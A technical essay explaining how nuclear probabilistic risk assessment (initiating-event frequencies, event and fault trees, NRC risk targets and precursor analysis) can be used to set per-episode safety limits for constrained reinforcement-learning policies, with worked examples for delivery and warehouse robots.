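# Initiating-event frequencies and conditional failure probabilities: nuclear risk assessment as a model for safety limits on learned policies

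## Rates, probabilities, policies and episodes

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how often a complicated installation will have a serious accident. Nuclear engineers, its best-known users, list the disturbances that could start an accident in a reactor. For each one, they estimate how often it occurs and the probability that the plant then fails to control it, and multiply the two numbers. They then add up the products. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A robot trained this way can hurt people, so researchers often add a second number, called a cost, and train the program to keep it under a limit.

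The two fields state their limits in different units. A nuclear regulator sets a tolerable number of accidents per year, while a learning algorithm takes a limit per episode, meaning one bounded run of the system, such as a single trip or delivery.

Suppose a small wheeled robot makes 10,000 parcel deliveries a year along a town's pavements, and the council will tolerate one collision with a person every ten years. All figures for the robot are illustrative. The limit is then 0.1 collisions a year, or 0.00001 per delivery. Calculating 0.00001 is easier than determining what kind of number it is and whether a learning algorithm's limit is a number of the same kind.

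### Rates and probabilities

A rate, which nuclear engineers also call a frequency, is a number of events per unit of time and can take any positive value. If people step into the robot's path 1,000 times a year, the rate is 1,000 per year, or nearly three per day. A probability has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. The probability that somebody steps out on a given day is about 94%, by the formula below. *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff course, assigns a frequency to the initiating event, the unplanned disturbance that calls on a reactor's safety systems, and a probability to every other event in the assessment.

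Turning a rate into a probability takes a model of how events fall in time. The usual choice is the Poisson process. It assumes that events come one at a time, at a constant average rate, and that the number in one stretch of time has no bearing on the number in any other. Let m be the expected count over some period, which is the rate multiplied by the length of the period. Cut the period into n tiny slices, each with a chance m/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − m/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−m) as the slices shrink. So

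probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−m).

For small m, this probability is close to m, because 1 − exp(−m) = m − m²/2 + m³/6 − … and the terms after the first are tiny. The m²/2 is roughly the chance of two events in the period. It is subtracted because two events add two to the expected count, but the probability of at least one event includes that case only once.

At the council's limit, the robot has an expected 0.01 collisions in 1,000 deliveries, and the chance of at least one is 0.00995. Over a year, the expected count is 0.1 and the chance is 0.095. Over five years, they are 0.5 and 0.39, so the shortcut of using the expected count as the probability is clearly inaccurate. The NRC course recommends the shortcut only for expected counts below 0.1. In its industry-scale example, 100 plants run for 40 years, each with one expected core-damage accident per 10,000 years. The expected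 count is 0.4, and the chance of at least one accident is 0.33.

Real events often break the Poisson assumptions. Icy mornings, for instance, come in runs. But the probability of at least one event never exceeds the expected count, however the events cluster, so a small expected count is a cautious estimate of that probability.

### Where probabilistic risk assessment came from

Engineers wanted such numbers for reactors long before they could produce them. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for American weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company realised within eight months that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the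 paths to failure, the failure data did not suit the method, and the statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The Commission thought these figures impossibly optimistic and blamed the difficulty of estimating accidents in which several parts fail from a shared cause.

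The first full-scope assessment was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. They had to estimate the risk because they could not measure it. Reactors of the relevant type had run commercially for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. The team drew event trees, diagrams that follow a disturbance through the success or failure of each safety system. They estimated each system's failure probability from data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error, and combined the results into a core-melt probability of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the expected number of melts in 200 reactor-years is 0.01. Even at ten times that rate, the chance of no melts would have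 been about 90%, so the operating record was too short to distinguish the two rates.

A review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study's method was valuable, but that the study understated its uncertainties and its executive summary claimed too much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk values. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this as a partial rejection, and attributes the criticism to unsound comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and thin peer review. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as more important than people had thought. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, later judged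 the study's frequencies "more or less right". The NRC's warning still matters for anyone who wants to put a safety limit into a learning algorithm, because such a limit is an absolute risk value.

### Policies, episodes and costs

The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, each describing the robot and its surroundings at one moment, a set of actions, transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose actions from what it observes. An episode is one run of the policy, from the depot until the robot delivers the parcel or time runs out.

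Constrained reinforcement learning adds a safety cost to each step. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the usual form of the problem:

maximise expected total reward per episode, subject to expected total cost per episode ≤ d.

The limit d is the cost budget. "Expected" means the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by how likely each is. Many algorithms handle the budget by subtracting multiplier × (expected cost − d) from the reward, and they raise the multiplier for as long as the average cost stays above d.

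This does not guarantee that the trained policy will meet the budget. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a budget of 25, and four of them ended with average costs between 47 and 55. The fifth, constrained policy optimization, averaged 19, but it earned about a ninth of the reward of the best performers, and the costliest tenth of its episodes averaged 139. A budget on the mean allows such high-cost episodes. For example, if 90 episodes in 100 have zero cost and the other ten cost 100 each, the mean is 10. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also keep to the budget in expectation and still take an isolated unsafe action.

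The averaging is less of a problem for a regulator than it looks, since accidents per year is also an average. The bigger problem is what the cost counts. In Tetteh and Fleming's simulated running tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. A budget of 25 therefore means 25 speeding steps, which nobody can convert into accidents per year without knowing how often speeding leads to an accident.

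The conversion works if the cost is chosen as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), which assigns a cost of 1 when the system first enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step. An episode's total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it is 1. Expected cost therefore equals the per-episode violation probability, the chance that at least one violation occurs in an episode, and the budget becomes a tolerated failure probability. (Wagener and colleagues use discounting, which gives later steps less weight, so their probability is a weighted average over episodes of different lengths. The equality is direct for an episode of fixed length without discounting.) The council's 0.00001 per delivery can be used directly as the budget, provided that a delivery ends at the first collision.

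If the cost accrues on every unsafe step, expected cost is at least as large as the probability of a violation, and usually larger. A robot that pins somebody's foot for 40 steps, for example, incurs a cost of 40 from one collision. A budget of 0.00001 would still keep the collision probability below 0.00001, but it would also rule out policies that meet the council's limit. A budget of 25 would hardly limit the probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable choice of cost can imply a limit on the probability of violation, but the two kinds of limit are not equivalent.

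Many algorithms nevertheless use cumulative cost, partly for a practical reason. Learning algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction of change that raises reward or lowers cost fastest. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the lack of a ready gradient formula for probability limits as the main obstacle to using them, and provides one. Mestres and colleagues derive a formula that covers both kinds of limit, and they have used their method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone.

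### The identity

With violations counted once each, the nuclear calculation and the robot's take the same form:

total rate of accidents = sum over types of (arrival rate × conditional failure probability).

For a reactor, the types are initiating events and the total is the core-damage frequency, which the NRC compares with an objective of less than one in 10,000 per year. For a policy, the types are situations, which are defined kinds of dangerous circumstances it may enter during an episode. A situation's arrival rate is the expected number of times the policy enters it per episode. Its conditional violation probability is the chance that the policy breaks the safety constraint once it is there. Suppose the delivery robot's maker has estimated both factors for three situations.

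| Situation | Arrival rate (per delivery) | Conditional violation probability | Collisions per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian steps into the path | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| Cyclist rides on the pavement | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Ice on a slope | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.11 |

Expected counts add, so the total is correct as long as every collision belongs to exactly one row and each probability is the true average over entries into that situation. The split is useful because different people can estimate the two columns from different data, and because it shows which situations the collisions come from. Ice is the rarest situation here, at five encounters a year, but it contributes the most expected collisions, nearly half the total.

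The total also exceeds the council's limit of 0.1. A risk assessment only produces an estimate, which somebody then compares with a target. If the estimate is too high, somebody has to change the machine or keep it indoors in frost. Rasmussen's team did not make that comparison, and left a broader part of society to decide how much risk is acceptable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which draws partly on nuclear practice, proposes the same division of labour: developers of advanced AI model the risks, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set beforehand.

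A constrained learning algorithm, by contrast, applies the limit during training. It estimates expected cost from sample episodes and keeps changing the policy while the estimate is above the budget. If the estimate is too low, the push to reduce cost weakens before the robot has met the council's target.

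## How a core-damage frequency is calculated

The calculation of a core-damage frequency has two factors because a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Shutting down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first several per cent of full power. If nothing removes this decay heat, the cooling water boils away and the fuel overheats. Core damage therefore usually requires both a disturbance that shuts the reactor down and a failure of the systems that should cool it afterwards.

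### What counts as an initiating event

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory count the disturbances for the NRC. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed the record from 1988 to 2022 and included an event only if it met all of four criteria:

- The reactor was critical when the sequence began, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction, and it was producing enough power to heat its coolant.
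- The sequence included an unplanned reactor trip, a rapid shutdown that was not on the day's operating schedule.
- The event happened at a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. (Johnson and Ma leave out two plants, Fort St. Vrain and LaCrosse.)
- The plant's owner described it in a licensee event report, which owners must send to the NRC after certain kinds of event.

None of these criteria depends on how dangerous the event was. A turbine fault that trips the reactor counts even if every safety system then works. Finding during a routine test that an emergency generator has been broken for a month does not count, because the reactor did not trip. Most counted events are mild. Of the 41 entries for 2022, 34 were general transients, which are trips whose cause had no direct effect on the systems that remove decay heat.

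The requirement that the reactor be critical also excludes some serious events. In September 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas carried out two incompatible operations at once and drained 9,200 gallons of coolant from a reactor in cold shutdown. They spotted the problem immediately and closed a valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the event with a core-damage probability of 0.003, one of the higher values in the agency's records. Johnson and Ma's frequencies exclude such events, so analysts have to estimate shutdown risk separately.

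Faults that appear after the trip are harder to classify. Suppose a turbine fault trips a reactor, and ten minutes later the main feedwater pumps stop. These pumps supply the water that normally carries heat away. Johnson and Ma record the turbine fault as the initial plant fault, the event that led to the trip. They also search the period before and shortly after the trip for what they call functional impacts, which are events that could impair the removal of decay heat, such as a loss of feedwater. They record these regardless of the order in which they occurred. The trip in this example therefore appears twice in their data, as a general transient and as a loss of feedwater.

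Johnson and Ma consider it proper to use the second entry as an initiating event only if the analyst's model of the plant does not already include the loss of feedwater as a conditional failure, meaning one that may happen after another event has started the sequence. Suppose that 1,000 years of operation produced 430 general transients, and that feedwater failed after four of them. If the model gave feedwater a probability of 4/430, or about 0.009, of failing after a general transient, it would already produce four such losses per 1,000 years. An analyst who also added 0.004 per year to the frequency of feedwater loss as an initiating event would count those losses twice. If the model had no such conditional failure and the analyst ignored the four losses, the total would omit them.

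A fault can be counted in either the initiating-event frequency or the conditional failure probability, but it should be counted in only one. The laboratory's data do not determine which, because a trip with several functional impacts is counted in several categories. Johnson and Ma accept that this slightly raises some frequencies, but they believe the excess is within the uncertainty of their estimates.

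### Estimating the frequencies

For a common event, the frequency is roughly the number of events divided by the time in which they could have occurred. Johnson and Ma measure that time in reactor critical years. A reactor critical year is 8,760 hours of critical operation, so a reactor that runs for 90% of a calendar year accumulates 0.9 reactor critical years.

They also have to decide how far back to count. Older records make an estimate steadier by adding events, but plants may run differently now. For each category, Johnson and Ma chose a baseline period in which the rate looked roughly constant. The periods start in different years and all end in 2020. The table gives six of their sixteen categories. Three of the rows cover only pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two American types. In these reactors, water under high pressure takes heat from the fuel and passes it through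 thin tubes to a second circuit, where water boils into steam that drives the turbine.

| Initiating event | Baseline period | Events | Reactor critical years | Mean frequency per reactor critical year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General transient, pressurised-water reactors | 2016–2020 | 126 | 299.69 | 0.43 |
| Loss of offsite power (the supply from the grid) | 2009–2020 | 32 | 1,102.94 | 0.029 |
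| Loss of condenser heat sink, pressurised-water reactors | 2006–2020 | 23 | 909.68 | 0.0253 |
| Loss of feedwater | 2011–2020 | 20 | 913.16 | 0.0219 |
| Steam generator tube rupture (a leak between the two circuits) | 1988–2020 | 3 | 1,962.39 | 0.00178 |
| Loss of a vital DC bus (a line that feeds controls and instruments) | 1988–2020 | 2 | 2,951.80 | 0.000847 |

A pressurised-water reactor has a general transient about once every two years of operation and loses offsite power about once every 34 years. It would lose a vital DC bus about once every 1,200 years, which is far longer than any reactor will run, so no plant could estimate that frequency from its own history. The laboratory therefore pools the records of the whole American fleet.

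The pooled plants may not be alike. Where the data allow it, Johnson and Ma assume that each plant has its own rate and that these rates follow a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities using two parameters, α and β, and has a mean of α/β. They fit the distribution to the differences between plants, a method called empirical Bayes. For loss of offsite power, α is 1.15 and β is 39.69, which gives the mean of 0.029. Under this distribution, about nine plants in ten have rates between 0.002 and 0.083 losses a year. The fleet's mean could therefore be badly wrong for a particular plant, such as one on a hurricane coast.

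Two losses of a vital DC bus, one in 1999 and one in 2011, are too few to show any difference between plants. Johnson and Ma treat the fleet as uniform in such cases and use a standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior. Before seeing any data, it gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(−1/2). If events follow a Poisson process, the probability of seeing n events in T years is proportional to λⁿ exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

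λ^(n − 1/2) exp(−λT),

which is a gamma distribution with α = n + 1/2 and β = T. Its mean is (n + 1/2)/T. For the DC bus,

(2 + 0.5) / 2,951.8 = 0.000847 per reactor critical year.

The extra half-event raises this estimate by a quarter, since 2/2,951.8 is 0.00068. It would barely change the estimate for loss of offsite power, which is based on 32 events. The formula is most useful when an event has never occurred. A plain count would then give a frequency of zero and remove the event from the risk total, while the Jeffreys estimate for zero events in the same 2,951.8 years is 0.00017. The DC bus figure remains uncertain even with more than three decades of records from an entire national fleet, because 90% of the gamma distribution's weight lies between about 0.0002 and 0.0019, a range of almost a factor of ten.

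To check whether the baseline rates still hold, Johnson and Ma calculate a warning level for each category. This level is a number of events that the fleet would have at most a 5% chance of reaching in a year if the rate had not changed. For loss of offsite power in 2022, the warning level was nine events, and none occurred. All sixteen categories stayed below their warning levels that year.

This check is weak for rare events. The warning level for loss of a vital DC bus was two events in the year, and the expected number across the fleet was 0.07. If the true rate had risen fivefold, the chance of seeing two or more would have been about 5%. The check is also designed to catch increases rather than decreases. Losses of offsite power became rarer over the last ten years of the data, with 17 events in 903.7 reactor critical years. That is a rate of 0.019 per reactor critical year, about a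 third below the baseline.

An analyst therefore has several defensible frequencies to choose from. The NRC's own plant models do not use this table. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the inputs for those models separately and updates them every four or five years, according to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*.

### Event trees and fault trees

The other factor is the conditional core-damage probability, the chance that a given initiating event leads to core damage. Engineers calculate it from the failure probabilities of the systems meant to prevent that damage. They can't estimate it by counting past cases because almost none of the recorded events damaged a core.

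Analysts begin with an event tree, which starts at the initiating event and forks at each safety function the plant then needs, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with either a safely cooled reactor or a damaged core. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at its forks, each conditional on what has already happened along the path.

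Loss of offsite power is a useful example because it can contribute heavily to a plant's risk. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1998–2013* reports that, at some American plants, risk analyses attribute over 70% of the overall risk to losing all alternating-current power, which happens when both the grid and the plant's emergency supply fail.

When the grid supply fails, the reactor trips and diesel generators should start and power the cooling pumps. If they do not, the plant still has some protection. A pump driven by steam can cool a pressurised-water reactor without alternating current, and batteries can run the controls for some hours, while the operators try to restore a generator or the grid. Suppose that emergency power fails in one loss of offsite power in 1,000, and that the remaining cooling or the recovery then fails in one case in ten. Both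 numbers are invented. With Johnson and Ma's frequency, this sequence has a rate of

0.029 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor critical year,

or about three per million years. The core can also be damaged when the generators work, if the pumps they power all fail. If the chance of that is 0.00002, also an invented figure, the tree has four sequences.

| Emergency power | Cooling or recovery | Outcome | Probability after a loss of offsite power |
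| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works (0.999) | Works (0.99998) | Safe | 0.99898 |
| Works (0.999) | Fails (0.00002) | Core damage | 0.00002 |
| Fails (0.001) | Works (0.9) | Safe | 0.0009 |
| Fails (0.001) | Fails (0.1) | Core damage | 0.0001 |

The probabilities of the two damage sequences add up to a conditional core-damage probability of 0.00012. Multiplying this by the initiating-event frequency of 0.029 per reactor critical year gives a core-damage frequency of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor critical year for this initiating event. A real tree has many more forks, so analysts use a computer to follow the paths.

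Engineers get the probabilities at the forks from fault trees. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough, so the analyst can add their probabilities if these are small. At an AND gate, all of the failures below must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the failures are independent.

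Suppose the plant has two emergency generators and needs only one. Each has a 0.01 chance of failing to start and a 0.02 chance of stopping before grid power returns. Either fault disables the generator, so an OR gate gives each one a failure probability of about 0.03. The plant loses emergency power if both fail, so an AND gate gives 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. A common-cause failure, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank, could also stop both at once. If its probability is 0.0001, another OR gate brings the total to the 0.001 in the event tree. These inputs are again invented, but engineers can estimate real ones from tests and repair records, because generators fail far more often than reactor cores. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) used plant models of this kind to evaluate the unreliability of emergency power at 93 American reactors.

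Each initiating event needs its own event tree because the event can disable some of the plant's defences. After a general transient, the grid still supplies the pumps, and the emergency generators are needed only if the grid then fails. After a loss of offsite power, the main feedwater pumps and the condenser are usually unavailable from the start, and everything that needs alternating current depends on the generators. Losing a vital DC bus can disable the controls of undamaged equipment. After a steam generator tube rupture, the pumps still run, but coolant leaks into the secondary circuit until the operators isolate the leak and lower the pressure.

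If an analyst used one average probability of cooling failure for every kind of trip, it would be far too low for a loss of offsite power. Most trips are general transients, in which the plant still has grid power, so the average would mostly reflect those cases.

Operators' actions also appear in the trees, as failures and as recoveries. On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio tripped from 90% power with one main feedwater pump tripped and the other unavailable. Emergency feedwater should have taken over, but the operators mistakenly cut it off from both steam generators. A relief valve then opened three times and did not close again at the proper pressure. The operators closed a second valve behind it, restored emergency feedwater by working on the equipment directly, and prevented core damage. An event tree would show this as a path with failures at emergency feedwater and the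 relief valve, and a success at recovery. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the event a conditional core-damage probability of 0.01.

### The total and the target

The next table repeats the multiplication for five of the events above and adds the products. The frequencies come from Johnson and Ma. The conditional probabilities are invented, and only the one for loss of offsite power comes from the worked example.

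| Initiating event | Frequency per reactor critical year | Conditional core-damage probability (invented) | Core-damage accidents per million reactor critical years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General transient | 0.43 | 0.000002 | 0.86 |
| Loss of offsite power | 0.029 | 0.00012 | 3.48 |
| Loss of condenser heat sink | 0.0253 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.00178 | 0.0005 | 0.89 |
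| Loss of a vital DC bus | 0.000847 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| Total | | | 6.33 |

General transients are about 500 times as frequent as losses of a DC bus, but with these numbers they contribute the same amount of risk. Loss of offsite power contributes more than half of the total.

The total is 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor critical year. For a plant that runs 90% of the time, it is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per calendar year, well below the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. But that benchmark is for the plant's total risk, and the table leaves out most of Johnson and Ma's categories, as well as fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and accidents during shutdown. A plant could fall well below the benchmark on these five rows and still exceed it because of fire.

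The benchmark appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide is for owners of existing reactors who want permission to change the terms of their licence, for example to test a pump less often. NRC regulatory guides describe methods that the agency's staff will accept, but "compliance with them is not required". An owner may use another method if that method gives the NRC an adequate basis for its decision.

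The staff look at how much the change would add to the core-damage frequency and, for larger additions, at the total:

| Calculated increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the application |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | It considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total. If the total may be considerably above 10⁻⁴, the owner should be looking for ways to reduce it. |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | It considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. |
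| More than 10⁻⁵ | It would not normally consider the change. |

Suppose the owner in the worked example wants to overhaul the generators less often, which would raise the chance of losing emergency power from 0.001 to 0.002. The frequency of the damage sequence without generators would double, adding 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor critical year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per calendar year. The owner would then have to show that the plant's total core-damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴, and the five rows above would not be enough to show this.

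The staff also use limits ten times lower for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Both sets of limits derive from the NRC's safety goals, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the public's other risks. Core-damage frequency is a proxy for one of the risks that the goals cover, an individual's chance of eventually dying of cancer caused by an accident.

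The rows of the risk table have no individual limits, so an owner can have a high contribution from loss of offsite power as long as the sum is acceptable. However, the NRC restricts trading between initiating events when an owner combines several changes in one application. The owner should not offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a tube rupture, with a reduction in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake, even if the sum is unchanged. The staff also track the cumulative effect of successive changes. Otherwise, an owner could add almost 10⁻⁵ to the core-damage frequency in ten steps, each just under 10⁻⁶.

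The NRC describes the boundaries between the regions as indicative and deliberately draws them blurred. It examines an application more closely as the numbers approach a boundary, and an owner whose numbers fall just over one can argue that the calculation overstates the risk. Even if the numbers are acceptable, the change must also leave adequate safety margins and preserve defence in depth, the practice of keeping several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC values defence in depth partly because it may help against failures that nobody thought to include in the model.

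Each input to the calculation is uncertain, so the total is a range of possible values with different weights. The NRC compares the mean of that range with the limits. Adding means is safe. The guide justifies it by the independence of the different hazards, but means add even when the quantities are dependent. Multiplying them is not always safe, because two inputs may share the same unknown value. Take the two generators again, and suppose engineers think that the failure probability of this model of generator is either 0.01 or 0.05, with equal confidence in each. The mean is 0.03, and squaring it gives 0.0009 for the loss of both. But if one generator's true value is 0.05, so is the other's. The correct mean is

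(0.01² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.0013,

which is 44% higher. In general, the mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so greater uncertainty about p makes the shortcut worse. The NRC therefore prefers that analysts carry the whole range of each input through the calculation, with shared inputs taking the same value each time, unless they can show that the effect is unimportant.

The sum can also mix pessimistic estimates with realistic ones. Analysts often use deliberately pessimistic assumptions for fires or earthquakes and refine them only if the result looks important. Adding such a result to a realistic figure for loss of offsite power can overstate the total and make the wrong hazard look dominant. The NRC's staff do not accept or reject a plant on the total alone, and they expect owners to know which hazards contribute most to it and how realistic each estimate is.

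### Conditional probabilities for real events

The NRC examines the second factor using events that begin an accident sequence but stop short of core damage, because these are much more common than core damage itself. In its 1978 report, the Lewis panel had recommended applying the Reactor Safety Study's methods to such precursors, real events that could have been the first part of a serious accident. After Three Mile Island, an inquiry called for the systematic evaluation of operating experience, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

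When an initiating event has occurred at a plant, an analyst sets its probability to 1 in the plant's risk model. The analyst changes the model to match what else went wrong, calculates the chance that further failures would have led to core damage, and then considers whether the crew could have restored or repaired what had failed. The result is the conditional core-damage probability for that event. It is still calculated from the model, so a wrong failure probability in the model will make it wrong too. But the analyst has to compare the model's sequence with a real one, and the NRC uses the differences to correct its models, for example by adding a recovery action that operators used.

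The programme also covers periods when equipment was out of order but no trip occurred. In such cases, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For instance, if a failed generator raised a plant's core-damage frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year for 94 days, the added probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 94/365, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Such a fault is a precursor if the added probability is at least 10⁻⁶. For an initiating event, the threshold is the greater of 10⁻⁶ and the same plant's conditional core-damage probability after an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or its condenser. The higher threshold keeps ordinary trips out of the count. The NRC calls a precursor significant if its probability is at least 10⁻³, and reports it to Congress. The most recent significant precursor on its 2024 list dates from 2002, when Davis-Besse was found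 to have cracked nozzles and a degraded reactor vessel head, with a probability of 0.006.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 licensee event reports for 2024. An initial screening removed 141, leaving 24 for full analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and an inspection finding with no event report brought the total to ten. Eight of the ten were equipment faults, mostly in emergency generators or their supporting equipment, and the other two were initiating events. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

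One of the two initiating events in 2024 was a loss of offsite power at Unit 1 of the South Texas Project on 24 July. The reactor tripped automatically, and the emergency generators and auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The NRC calculated a conditional core-damage probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000.

An event at the Waterford plant in Louisiana four months earlier had a higher conditional probability of core damage but did not qualify as a precursor. A transformer failed and caught fire, the reactor tripped, and damage to a second transformer cut off outside power to half of the safety equipment. An emergency generator then supplied that equipment. Analysts put the conditional probability at 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold was higher at Waterford because losing feedwater and the condenser would be more dangerous there. Since thresholds vary by plant,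 a count of precursors does not include every event above one fixed level of danger.

It would be a mistake to replace the invented 0.00012 in the worked example with the South Texas figure, which is a thirtieth as large. Doing so would lower the result from 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents a year from loss of offsite power. But the frequency of 0.029 covers every loss of offsite power, so the probability that multiplies it has to be an average over all of them, including the worst. Only two of the decade's 74 precursors reached 10⁻⁴. Both were losses of offsite power, and Hunter attributes about 65% of the total risk from all 74 to those two.

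## The same calculation for a learned policy

To apply the core-damage sum to a learned policy, somebody has to define when a situation begins and which situation each violation belongs to. Number the types of situation 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Nᵢ be the number of times the policy enters situation i during an episode, so that its average, E[Nᵢ], is the arrival rate. An entry ends when the danger passes or when the policy violates the safety constraint, so it contains either one violation or none. Let pᵢ be the conditional violation probability, the fraction of entries into situation i that end in a violation. If every violation belongs to exactly one entry, then

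expected violations per episode = E[N₁] × p₁ + E[N₂] × p₂ + …

This holds because a million episodes contain about a million × E[Nᵢ] entries into situation i, and a fraction pᵢ of those end in a violation. The situations do not have to be independent. The sum is still correct if, for example, a blocked aisle makes it more likely that somebody steps out.

In this example with invented figures, a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse makes 10,000 trips a year, and its owner will tolerate 0.01 collisions a year. Each trip is one episode, so the limit is 0.01/10,000, or 10⁻⁶, collisions per episode.

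| Situation | Arrival rate (entries per episode) | Entries per year | Conditional violation probability | Expected violations per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person steps out | 0.01 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Blocked aisle | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sensor dropout | 0.0001 | 1 | 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | 1,101 | | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is equivalent to 0.008 collisions a year, so the robot meets its target with a fifth of the allowance to spare.

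The conditional probability must be averaged over entries, and an average over episodes can give a different answer. Suppose half of the trips are in quiet periods, with 0.05 blocked aisles per trip and a violation probability of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per blocked aisle. The other half are in busy periods, with 0.15 blocked aisles per trip and a violation probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per blocked aisle. Three quarters of the blocked aisles occur in busy periods, so the average over entries is 2 × 10⁻⁶, as in the table. Weighting the two kinds of trip equally would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and underestimate the row by a quarter.

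The rule for assigning violations must also put each one in exactly one row. If a person steps out during a sensor dropout and the robot hits them, the collision could belong to either row, and an analyst who entered it in both would count it twice. The analyst can assign the collision to whichever situation began last or give the combination its own row. A separate row is better if the robot performs much worse with both problems than with either alone. Collisions during ordinary driving also need a row, or the total will omit them.

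### From expected violations to a probability

The table gives an expected number of collisions, but some learning algorithms limit the probability that an episode contains at least one. If V is the number of violations in an episode, Markov's inequality relates the two:

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V].

The warehouse robot's chance of a collision on any one trip is therefore at most 8 × 10⁻⁷.

The ratio of the two quantities is the average number of violations in episodes that have at least one. The ratio is 1 if the episode ends at the first violation, and close to 1 if violations are rare and independent.

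Even when collisions are rare, the expected number per trip can be well above the probability that a trip has any. A robot that has lost track of its position might hit four shelves before anyone stops it. If all collisions came in fours, an expected 8 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip would mean a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁷ that a trip had any. The expected number would still be an upper bound on that probability, but it would be four times too high. The owner's limit is on the number of collisions, so the expected number is the right one to compare with it. If the owner cared only about how many trips had a collision, the probability would be the right one.

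### Where an episode begins

A developer might simulate only the emergencies. Each episode would begin when a person steps out, the robot meets a blocked aisle or a sensor fails, and it would end when the robot had dealt with the problem or hit something. The standard mathematics allows this. Mestres and colleagues, for example, draw the first state of each episode from a fixed probability distribution and calculate the probability of a violation over that distribution, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. If every possible first state is a dangerous situation, the distribution supplies the relative frequencies of the initiating events. The policy cannot change them because it has not yet acted. An event tree also starts with a disturbance that has already happened.

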